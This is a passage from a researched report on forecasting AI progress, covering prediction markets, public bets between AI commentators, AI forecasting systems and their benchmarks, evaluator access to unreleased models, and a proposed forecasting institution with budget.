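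That is true once the insiders have traded, but before they do, the risk of trading against them can make prices less informative. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of coming out this month. A fifth of traders know the answer, and the rest buy "yes" or "no" at random. When someone buys "yes", there is a 60% chance that the answer is yes, so an outsider who sells "yes" shares must charge at least 60¢ to break even. By the same reasoning, she can't afford to pay more than 40¢ for one. Until somebody trades, the market shows only that the chance is between 40% and 60%. If the outsiders stop offering to trade, there may be no price at all.

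Insiders also know most about events that are days away. A price that jumps two days before a release is accurate but of little help to a government that wants to know what AI will be able to do in two years.

### Reliance on one leaderboard

The "best AI model" markets depend on LMArena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one, as Contrary Research explains. The markets therefore forecast which company's answers visitors will prefer, which may have little to do with who has the best system for research or programming.

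Small details in a market's rules can decide who gets paid. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* uses scores from the LMArena leaderboard with "style control" on, a setting that adjusts for the length and formatting of answers. Accrue's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model this year?* uses the scores with style control off. A company can lead on one setting and not on the other. The final tiebreaker in Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* is alphabetical order, so Google would beat xAI if the two were still tied.

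A market that relies on one source also gives people a reason to tamper with that source. Polymarket relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War to settle whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. According to *Mantic Monday*, the institute's map briefly and falsely showed the town as captured a few hours before the deadline, and Polymarket paid out on "yes". The institute called the change unapproved and fired a staff member. Markets that rely on AI leaderboards create the same incentive, though there is no known case of anyone tampering with a leaderboard this way.

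### How the Olympiad markets paid out

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the Olympiad's six problems, just enough for gold. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* called the medals "unofficial", because only school students can win real ones. The markets reached different answers:

- Manifold's main market, with about 2,900 traders, would pay "yes" if either Christiano or his opponent, Eliezer Yudkowsky, acknowledged that AI had succeeded. Christiano did, and it paid "yes".
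- Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) paid "no", because both companies had used unreleased models. One trader objected that researchers had since got the solutions from a public model. The market's creator replied that they had given it hints.
- Polymarket had a market with 929 traders and $1 million in trades. It would pay "yes" if either of two named competitions showed that an AI had won. One of them, the IMO Grand Challenge, required the AI to be open source before the contest, which neither company's model was. In the last recorded trades, "no" shares cost 99.9¢.

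Polymarket used the same wording for 2026. In July 2026, systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu got perfect scores from official graders, yet "yes" shares still cost 15¢ to 22¢. Traders were betting on whether the result would count. Anyone who read only the title and the price would have concluded that AI probably couldn't win gold, even though it had reached that standard a year earlier.

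Kalshi's staff settle such disputes themselves. Polymarket leaves them to a vote by owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA, and voters on the losing side forfeit their stake to the winners. As in reciprocal scoring, each voter gains by predicting what the others will say. Usually the obvious prediction is that the others will vote for the truth, but in March 2025 it was not. Holders of "yes" shares in a market on a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States pushed for a vote while Polymarket's staff were away. With two minutes left, an employee recommended "no", saw that "yes" was winning and switched sides. "Yes" got 99% of the vote, although the apparent agreement had fallen through.

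### Three public bets

A bet between two people also implies a probability. Someone who risks s dollars to win t should accept only if they think their chance of winning is above s ÷ (s + t).

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, disagreed about how suddenly AI would improve. In February 2022 Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the next four Olympiads, with the AI built before that Olympiad, and took Yudkowsky's probability to be 16%. They staked only their reputations, and measured the gain or loss by the difference between their log scores. Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit if AI won gold, and Christiano would gain log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84) = 0.13 bits if it didn't.

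Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing "by end of 2025", which would allow an attempt months after the contest. Christiano said he would have given that version about a 10% chance. Before the 2025 contest, he published detailed rules for judging the bet, including the students' time limit of four and a half hours a day. He then conceded under his own, stricter version.

Christiano had also written that losing the bet to an AI gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal was weak evidence of progress, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. The same models could have scored very differently on an easier or harder set of problems.

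After ChatGPT got a D on economist Bryan Caplan's labour economics exam, Caplan bet Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, that AI would not do much better by January 2029. Under the terms in Caplan's *AI Bet!*, an AI of Barnett's choice will take Caplan's six most recent midterm exams, with one attempt at each. If it gets an A on at least five, Caplan owes Barnett $500. Otherwise, Barnett owes Caplan $500. Barnett paid in advance, in January 2023. Caplan grades the exams, but Barnett can appeal to another economist.

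Caplan relied on a base rate, his belief that at least 95% of new technologies disappoint. Three months later OpenAI's GPT-4 took the original exam and scored 73 out of 100, an A that would have been the fourth-best mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that base rates had "clearly failed" him, but he put his chance of winning at 10–15% and did not concede. Traders in a related market, listed on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, later put his chance at 7%. The bet is formally open for another two years.

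In December 2024 the AI critic Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI would be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if it can, and Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if it can't. To expect to come out ahead, Brundage needed to be more than 91% confident of winning. Soon after, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

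Some tasks in Miles Brundage's bet with Gary Marcus are ordinary, such as following the plot of a new film, but three require AI to produce a Pulitzer-quality book, an Oscar-quality screenplay and a Nobel-quality scientific discovery. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so it must do at least one of these three even if it does all the others. Scott Alexander, whose criticism the wiki page *Miles Brundage* reproduces, thought the terms were too easy on Marcus, given how dismissive Marcus's public statements about AI were.

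At the end of 2025, Marcus counted at most four completed tasks and possibly none. Mathematical results from 2026 strengthen Brundage's case for a Nobel-quality discovery, but the terms suggest limiting each task to about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution cost an estimated $10 million or more. A panel of judges with broad discretion will decide the outcome.

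### What a bet adds to a stated probability

To bet, two people must agree on what would prove one of them wrong, and *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) shows how carefully they can do this. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 that US economic output per person would grow by at least 15% in a year by the end of 2033. The terms name the exact data series, exclude a rebound from a recession and count only humans in the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems. The stakes rise with inflation. Nobody has to pay in advance, so the bet avoids the interest problem but relies on the losers paying.

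Losing a bet can also lead someone to explain their mistake. Barnett had earlier bet on slow AI progress, and in a comment on that bet's Manifold market he wrote that he hadn't thought carefully about the milestones. He realised that past trends implied he would lose unless progress slowed a lot.

A bet's odds are less informative than a stated probability because they give only an upper or lower limit on each side's estimate. The growth bet shows that MacAskill's side put the chance above 20% and the other side put it below, but not by how much. Even that limit is doubtful for Marcus and Brundage's bet, because both men promised to donate their stakes whatever happens, so the result affects only who chooses the charity.

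Another problem with bets about extreme outcomes is that money may be worth less to the winner. If an extra dollar mattered only half as much after explosive growth, MacAskill's side would need a 33% chance of winning to break even, instead of 20%. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a bet that runs until 2044. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output reaches four times its 2024 level or falls to half of it, and otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky might struggle to collect after a catastrophe that halved the world economy.

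## Can AI systems do the forecasting?

Prediction markets cover few questions about AI and often misprice those that resolve far in the future. An AI system can answer almost any forecasting question within minutes. The best systems now do about as well as the best people on ordinary questions about politics, business and economics, but there is much less evidence on how well they forecast AI progress.

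### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters are general language models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that takes them through a research process. In July 2026 Alexander asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a 7% chance, citing 212 sources. A system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar system from another company, Cassi AI. Most of these systems work in roughly four steps:

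1. A language model breaks the question into smaller ones, searches for information on each, and discards results that are irrelevant or out of date.
2. Several models, or one model several times, each estimate the probability.
3. The program takes the median of the estimates, or another model reads the reasoning behind them and chooses a final figure.
4. The program corrects for errors that it made in the past.

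The last step often uses a method called Platt scaling. If p is the original probability and p′ the corrected one, then:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

The developers choose a and b to fit questions that have already resolved. With a = 0 and b = 1.3, for example, a forecast of 80% becomes 86% and a forecast of 5% becomes 2%. Metaculus (2026) found that this correction improved bots' Brier scores on yes/no questions by 0.016. It also estimated that a good program around a model improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models.

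### Why past events make a poor test

The quickest way to test an AI forecaster is to ask about events that have already happened. But the model may have learned the answer in training, or its search may find an article written after the event. Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve this. Metaculus cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend they didn't know the outcome.

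Several claims that AI had beaten the best human forecasters came from such tests. In one, an AI system scored 0.0934 on 177 past questions, against 0.0952 for a human crowd (lower is better). However, the researchers had applied Platt scaling, a statistical recalibration, only to the AI's forecasts. Without it, the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. The original result also didn't replicate on a different set of questions.

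In a live test, forecasters must answer before the outcome exists, so it can't leak to them. The drawback is having to wait for the results.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the best-known live test, ForecastBench, which has a new round of 500 yes/no questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from regularly updated sources, such as whether a measure of expected inflation will rise within a year. The other half are "market questions" from forecasting platforms, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally in the overall score.

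Superforecasters answered one round of questions, in July 2024, and newer AI systems have answered entirely different ones, so the institute adjusts each score for question difficulty. For market questions, it measures difficulty by how inaccurate the market price was. For dataset questions, it uses a statistical model that separates a question's difficulty from the forecaster's skill.

As a simplified example, suppose superforecasters scored 0.10 in 2024 and an old AI model scored 0.15 on the same questions. On this year's questions, the old model scores 0.12 and a new one scores 0.08. The new questions seem easier by 0.03, so the new model's score is adjusted to 0.11, slightly worse than the superforecasters'. But if outdated knowledge worsened the old model's score this year, the new questions are even easier than they seem, and the comparison makes the new model look better than it is.

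AI systems have improved steadily on this measure. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, gave these adjusted Brier scores in October 2025:

| Forecaster | Adjusted Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (released March 2023) | 0.131 |
| GPT-4.5 (released February 2025) | 0.101 |
| Superforecasters (July 2024) | 0.081 |

The best models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. A linear extrapolation projected that they would match the superforecasters' level in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

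Some of GPT-4.5's apparent skill on ForecastBench came from copying market prices. The benchmark provided the current prices, and the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. On 26 of 122 questions, its forecast was exactly the market price.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, which doesn't prove that they were equally good. The best system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that a system exactly as good as the superforecasters would do at least this badly by chance 41% of the time. The entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of 0.14 to 0.16, which is weak evidence that they were still behind the superforecasters.

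Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) gives later figures on ForecastBench's index, where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50% scores 50. The best AI systems scored 68.8, superforecasters scored 68.9, ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored just over 61.

The index appears to be 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of 0.097. The superforecasters' Brier score of 0.081 in October 2025 would have been 71.5 on this index. They made no new forecasts between the two scores, so the change must have come from the adjustment or from questions that resolved later. The change of 0.016 Brier points is almost as large as the gap GPT-4.5 still had to close.

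### Is the human baseline fair?

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the human baseline comes from a single exercise in 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. They normally discuss questions in teams, which earlier research found to be more accurate. The company also argues that nobody has checked whether the leading systems still rely on market prices.

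A reader made the opposite objection in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, arguing that the benchmark compares a single AI model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, which usually beats the crowd's typical member. Both objections are reasonable, because the baseline is probably harder to beat than one superforecaster but easier than a team that can discuss and update its forecasts.

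The institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The new round would remove the need to link 2024 to the present through older models, but it wouldn't address the point about teams unless the superforecasters work together.

### Metaculus's contests

Metaculus has tested people and AI systems on the same questions since 2024. Its contests, now called FutureEval, compare a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots. Metaculus chooses the bots by their results on other questions, so that they don't qualify through luck on the questions used in the comparison. It also hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them.

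The bots' score on a yes/no question is 100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome ÷ professionals' probability for it). A negative score means the professionals did better. The figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Season | Bots' average score | Significant win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
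| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If all the questions were yes/no, a score of −20 would mean that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the professionals did. At −1.25, the difference would be about 1%. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring score, so the bots may have been slightly better or still several points behind. The professionals did better on 64% of the 99 questions, but the bots often won by larger margins.

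Individual professionals still have an advantage over bots. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot, and in summer four did. Combining more bots doesn't close the gap, because weak ones lower the combined score. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest of about fifty questions, open to both people and bots. Alexander reports that in July 2026 Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. On 20 August, before it ended, a bot was in first place and bots held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, who works with Preseen, calls such results closer to an exhibition than a strict head-to-head test. Luck matters a lot with so few questions, and only two of the people in the spring Cup's top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer Cup.

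The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because chance limits how accurate anyone can be. Forecasting contests over the next year or two should test this prediction.

### Do they forecast AI progress well?

A good overall forecasting record is weak evidence that an AI system can forecast AI questions well. ForecastBench generates its dataset questions from sources on armed conflict, economics, share prices and Wikipedia articles. Artificial intelligence is one of 17 categories in Metaculus's spring contest, but Metaculus reports results by question type, not by subject. Some of the AI questions are also about business or government, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March.

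The limited evidence suggests that AI forecasters, like people, have underestimated AI progress. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters do so every year, and his example is the 5% forecast both gave for a Millennium Prize problem. But AI systems have rivalled top forecasters for only about a year, so people made most of the forecasts on record, and one missed forecast could be bad luck.

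There is still reason to expect AI forecasters to share the human bias. Metaculus tells its own bots to remember that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, "since the world changes slowly most of the time". This is sensible for most subjects, and 67% of the yes/no questions in the spring contest resolved as no. For AI benchmarks, however, it gives the bots the same habit that probably made superforecasters too cautious.

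Platt scaling can make this worse. If developers fit it to questions on which unlikely events rarely happened, it will push a low forecast for an AI breakthrough even lower. A model's training data also ends before its release, so it may not know about the latest AI systems unless it searches thoroughly.

Forecasts of AI's forecasting ability have also underestimated the pace of progress. LEAP asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports median answers of 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. The institute published these forecasts in February 2026, and five months later the best system had roughly matched the superforecasters' score. That falls short of beating it, but the straight-line extrapolation from October 2025 was a better guide than any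 of the three medians.

AI forecasters also answer questions unlike any they have been tested on. When Alexander asked two systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, one gave it a 1% chance and the other 2.2%. He supports such a treaty and remained hopeful because he thought the question was too unusual for the systems' record to count for much. He may be right, but this reasoning also makes it easy to reject an unwelcome forecast.

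### Conditional questions

Governments and funders often want to know what will happen if they adopt a policy. Several companies already offer such conditional forecasts from AI systems, but systems that do well on ordinary questions may not do as well on conditional ones. Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, apparently because the systems didn't fully understand the questions. Researchers there told Alexander that they think the systems are still worse than top superforecasters but expect them to improve gradually. They expected results from a new test within a few months.

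Checking whether an AI system's forecasts are consistent can reveal some errors before the outcomes are known. Suppose a system gives a 30% chance that a licensing law passes, a 20% chance of a major accident if it passes and a 10% chance if it doesn't. These forecasts imply that the overall chance of an accident is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 10% = 13%. If the system separately forecasts 25%, at least one of its four answers is wrong. Passing this check doesn't show that the answers are right.

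The institute's experiments with the strategy game *Freeciv* should provide a stronger test by comparing AI systems' ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts with the outcomes of replayed games. The findings will be useful for real policies only if the drop in accuracy from one type of forecast to the next is similar in the game and in the real world.

### What cheap forecasts change

At LEAP's rates, one question costs roughly $900 if all 60 superforecasters answer it. FutureSearch charges $8 per question, so 100 questions would cost $800. The most successful bot makers in Metaculus's autumn 2025 contest spent about $1.40 per question. At that rate, 1,000 forecasts a day would cost about $500,000 a year. An AI system could also update its forecasts whenever a company releases a model, or answer several versions of a question to show how much the forecast depends on the wording.

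But the questions still have to be settled, and at its estimated error rate, FutureSearch's automatic system would settle about 49 of every 1,000 wrongly. Updating a forecast daily produces more forecasts, but each question still has only one outcome to check them against.

Outcomes of questions about AI progress are correlated because they share causes. At an average correlation of 0.05, even a thousand questions would be only as informative as about 20 independent ones, so collecting many forecasts from AI systems won't quickly show whether they are good at forecasting AI.

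People can also lose some of the benefits of forecasting by leaving it to a machine. Harford points out that forecasting makes experts and decision-makers think through a problem together, and mentions research by Philip Tetlock and colleagues in which taking part in forecasting tournaments tended to reduce political polarisation.

### When a company's model forecasts the company

Forecasts of fast progress may help an AI company attract investors, and forecasts of low risk may help it avoid regulation. The company could train its model to give such forecasts, or the model could pick up a bias from the company's own announcements. No company is known to have deliberately biased its model's forecasts, but outsiders would find this hard to detect.

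Using independent forecasting companies doesn't remove the conflict, because most of them build on the large AI companies' models. Among the outside bot makers who answered Metaculus's spring survey, the ten with the best results all used recent OpenAI models. Their bots therefore rely partly on OpenAI's product when forecasting OpenAI's progress.

One way to check whether models' forecasts are biased towards their own makers is to have models from different companies forecast each other's progress. Suppose company A's model gives A a 60% chance of reaching a milestone and company B a 40% chance, while B's model gives A 50% and B 45%. Each model gives its own maker a higher chance than the other model does. General optimism about AI in A's model wouldn't explain this, because it would raise that model's figures for both companies. Over many questions, such a pattern would be evidence of bias,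 but it wouldn't show which model was closer to the truth, and the check would miss any bias that the models share.

An AI company can make a forecast about itself come true by delaying a release or choosing which test results to publish, even if the model that made the forecast is unbiased.

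## What would an institution need to forecast AI progress continuously?

Forecasting AI progress continuously means asking the same questions on a fixed schedule for years, settling them and publishing the scores. An institution that wanted to do this would need:

- a bank of questions whose wording stays the same
- measurements that outlast any one benchmark
- access to unreleased models
- an independent body to settle disputes
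- a stable panel of forecasters with a reason to be accurate
- published scores
- funding that lasts longer than the questions run
- a user who has said in advance what a forecast would change

Several organisations already do parts of this work, but none does all of it.

### Questions and measurements that last

LEAP repeats some of its questions each year, and AI Impacts has kept the wording of its main questions almost unchanged since 2016. The yearly survey by AI Digest and the AI Futures Project lets people skip any question, so the respondents may differ between questions. Each project also uses its own definitions, which makes it hard to compare forecasts across projects.

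A shared bank of questions would make forecasts comparable, as long as its managers handled changes in wording carefully. When they had to change a question, they could ask both versions for one quarter. Suppose the panel gives 30% under the old wording and 24% under the new one. If it gives 28% under the new wording a quarter later, the forecast has risen by four percentage points. Someone who saw only the 30% and the 28% would think it had fallen.

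A benchmark can saturate before forecasting questions about it resolve. According to the 2025 impact report from Epoch AI (2026), all AI systems together had solved only 17 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, by January 2026. In September, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. A question written in January about the Tier 4 score at the end of 2027 would have been almost useless by September.

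Epoch AI's capabilities index is the best existing answer to this problem, because new tests can replace saturated ones. Epoch AI is also developing a benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems whose solutions a computer can check and, with METR, a benchmark of complete software projects. But no organisation has promised both to have the next test ready before the current one saturates and to run the two on the same models for a while so that the series stays comparable.

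AI companies also pay for some of the measurements. OpenAI commissioned Tier 4, and xAI and Google DeepMind paid Epoch AI to evaluate their models on mathematics. Epoch AI discloses its funders and conflicts of interest, which lets readers judge for themselves. But a forecasting institution would be safer if its main measurements didn't depend on the companies it was measuring.

### Access to unreleased models

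Outsiders usually see a model only when its developer releases it. Suppose a company's best internal model is six months ahead of any public one. The capabilities index has been rising by about 15.5 points a year, so the internal model would score nearly eight points above the best public model. An outside forecaster who relied on public scores would underestimate current capabilities by that amount.

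Evaluators gained much more access in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. That exercise covered one month. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

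Anthropic can't veto this team's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its terms were stricter when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only the company's own report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication. It made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions.

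OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. In November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as OpenAI's assessors. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI and may publicly describe the limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

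OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot falls short of the promise.

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test unreleased models, mostly under voluntary agreements, so a company that dislikes the results can offer less access next time.

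All these evaluators mainly look for dangerous abilities, bad behaviour and weak safeguards. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model just before release is too late, because the model may already have done harm while the company was using it internally. Forecasters face the same delay, since a company may reach a milestone months before the public hears of it.

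Evaluators could shorten the delay by answering a few fixed questions every quarter, such as whether any internal model has passed 170 on the capabilities index. A yes or no would settle the question without revealing the exact score or how the company achieved it. The evaluators would have to stay out of the forecasting, because they would know some of the answers.

### Disputes, forecasters and scores

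The people who run a survey or platform usually settle its questions too. Metaculus appoints outside councils for only a small share of its questions, and Lifland settled the 2025 survey's questions while also forecasting in it. A standing board could settle disputed questions instead, using conflict-of-interest rules that already exist for evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, and OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

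LEAP comes closest to a stable panel, with paid experts and superforecasters who answer regularly. But some members will leave, and the median can then move even if nobody has changed their mind. The organisers should therefore always report the change among people who answered both times, as the Forecasting Research Institute did when it first repeated a LEAP question.

Published scores are less common than published forecasts. Metaculus keeps a public track record and the *State of AI Report* grades its own predictions every year, but LEAP still seems to have no overall accuracy report. A yearly report should cover every question whose deadline has passed, including those that were forecast badly, and show how "no change" and "the trend continues" would have scored on the same questions.

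### What governments have tried

IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran the best-known government forecasting programmes. Its Aggregative Contingent Estimation tournament (ACE), which began in 2011, identified the first superforecasters. Its later Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC) tested combinations of people and machines and, like ACE, ended because it was a research programme.

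The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a policy memo, explains why these programmes changed so little in everyday intelligence work. The organisers needed many questions that were easy to write and settle to test accuracy, so they gave up relevance to policy. Attempts to bring probabilities into intelligence analysis then failed, largely because of internal politics.

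The public forecasting site Foretell, which covered technology and security, had three hosts within about five years. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened it in 2020. It became INFER in 2022, when the University of Maryland took over as host, and later moved to the research organisation RAND as the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

Britain's government started an internal forecasting tournament called Cosmic Bazaar in 2020. *The Economist* reported a year later that 1,300 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts, with 30 to 40 questions open at any time. Little has been published about it since, so outsiders can't tell how accurate the forecasts were or whether they affected any decisions.

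The Federation of American Scientists wants the US Director of National Intelligence to give the job of forecasting to an existing federally funded research centre with forecasting experience, such as one run by MITRE or RAND. Officials who need the answers would help write the questions, the forecasts would go into regular briefings, and someone would later review how the forecasts had influenced decisions. The proposal is about intelligence in general, but most of it would work for AI. A permanent centre would also be less likely to close when a research grant ends.

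Short-term funding is a problem outside government too. LEAP is planned to run for three years, until 2028, but some of its questions are about 2030 and 2040. Unless someone extends it, the organisers will stop work before those questions resolve.

### Who would use the forecasts?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which governments commissioned to inform their decisions, draws on work by the Forecasting Research Institute, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins. But it makes no specific policy recommendations, so it doesn't tie any forecast to an action.

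Funders come closer to using forecasts in their decisions. Luke Muehlhauser, who now directs AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, told Epoch AI that the expected timing of advanced AI is a key issue for the organisation's strategy, and that the organisation's analysis often uses numbers from Epoch AI's reports. Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have published a rule for what it would fund differently if the expected date moved by, say, three years. Without such a rule, nobody can check afterwards whether the forecasts changed what it funded.

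The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules for advanced AI models wrote in July 2025 that following developments at the frontier was "nobody's job" at the regulator, the EU AI Office, because its staff constantly faced urgent deadlines. They asked for a foresight unit with strong technical experience.

### Duties to forecast

Those rules are part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. They come close to requiring companies to forecast their own progress. Under the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute), each signatory defines risk tiers for its models and must then estimate when it will have a model that "exceeds the highest systemic risk tier already reached" by its existing ones.

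The estimates "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions", so the code allows probabilities without requiring them. Developers must explain their assumptions and uncertainties, and may use surveys or forecasts they produce with other companies. The measure has no scoring rule, so a developer whose forecasts are wrong every year could still satisfy it.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company could do better than the minimum. It has blanks for the probability of passing the current tier within a chosen number of months and for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the date. A company that filled these in could be scored like any other forecaster.

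Nobody seems to have published a full set of these estimates. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its framework under the code, sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but gives no date for reaching the next tier. The version OpenAI sends to the AI Office may include dates. OpenAI also promises to reassess the framework at least every 12 months, which is slow for this purpose. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between yearly reviews.

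California also requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic describes its own as a tiered system for evaluating what its models can do. Question writers can use the tiers to define an event, but someone still has to forecast when it will happen.

The companies that signed the EU code have discussed combining their estimates into a single forecast for the industry, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. A combined figure would hide each company's plans, which could make the companies more willing to share. But it would also hide which companies forecast badly, unless the AI Office scored the individual estimates privately.

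Outsiders have begun to forecast the tiers themselves. The Metaculus question *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached* (2025) had median dates of August 2027 and February 2028 for the next two levels of AI research ability, but only two people had answered. FutureSearch gave a 78% chance that Anthropic would formally reach a higher safety level by May 2027, relying heavily on the expectation that Anthropic would publish a risk report in time to document the change. The forecast is therefore partly about when Anthropic publishes, and a regulator that needs to know what the models can do should ask about their capabilities separately.

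### A quarterly programme of 40 questions

A small institution could combine these functions in a programme of 40 questions per quarter, counting the same measure with three deadlines as three questions.

| Type | Number | Example | Time until deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 12 (4 measures, 3 deadlines) | Highest score on the capabilities index | 3, 12 and 36 months |
| Use and resources | 8 (4 measures, 2 deadlines) | Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | 12 and 36 months |
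| Unreleased models | 6 (3 risks, 2 deadlines) | Whether any developer's internal model has passed a fixed cyber threshold | 6 and 12 months |
| Incidents and government action | 6 | Whether a government blocks the release of a model | 12 months |
| Conditional | 4 | Number of serious incidents if a licensing law passes, and if it doesn't | 12 months |
| Long-run | 4 | Whether most of the panel will agree that AGI exists | 10 years or more |

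Before each round, staff would check the latest models and publish the starting figures, so that nobody would forecast a threshold AI had already reached. The panel would answer within two weeks. AI forecasters would update their answers every week, and staff could call an extra round after a major surprise.

Each question would name a source and a backup source when it opened. Within two weeks after the deadline, the staff would propose an outcome based on the main source, and anyone could object during the following two weeks. A board of three outsiders would decide disputed cases and publish its reasons. Only the board could annul a question.

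The programme would need about eight staff: a director, two question writers, two people to collect data and settle questions, a statistician, a panel manager and someone to work with users. Its budget can be roughly estimated from what similar work costs now.

| Item | Basis | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 staff, including overheads | Epoch AI's 2025 spending: $5 million for 21 full-time staff | $1.9 million |
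| 60 superforecasters, 40 questions each per quarter | LEAP's pay, about $15 per question | $145,000 |
| 100 experts, 10 questions each per quarter | LEAP's pay, about $30 per question | $120,000 |
| Weekly AI forecasts on all 40 questions | FutureSearch's price of $8 per question | $17,000 |
| Prizes and disputes board | A guess | $150,000 |
| Total | | About $2.3 million |

The budget depends on Epoch AI, METR and others continuing to produce the measurements. If the institution had to pay for the measurements too, the total could easily triple.

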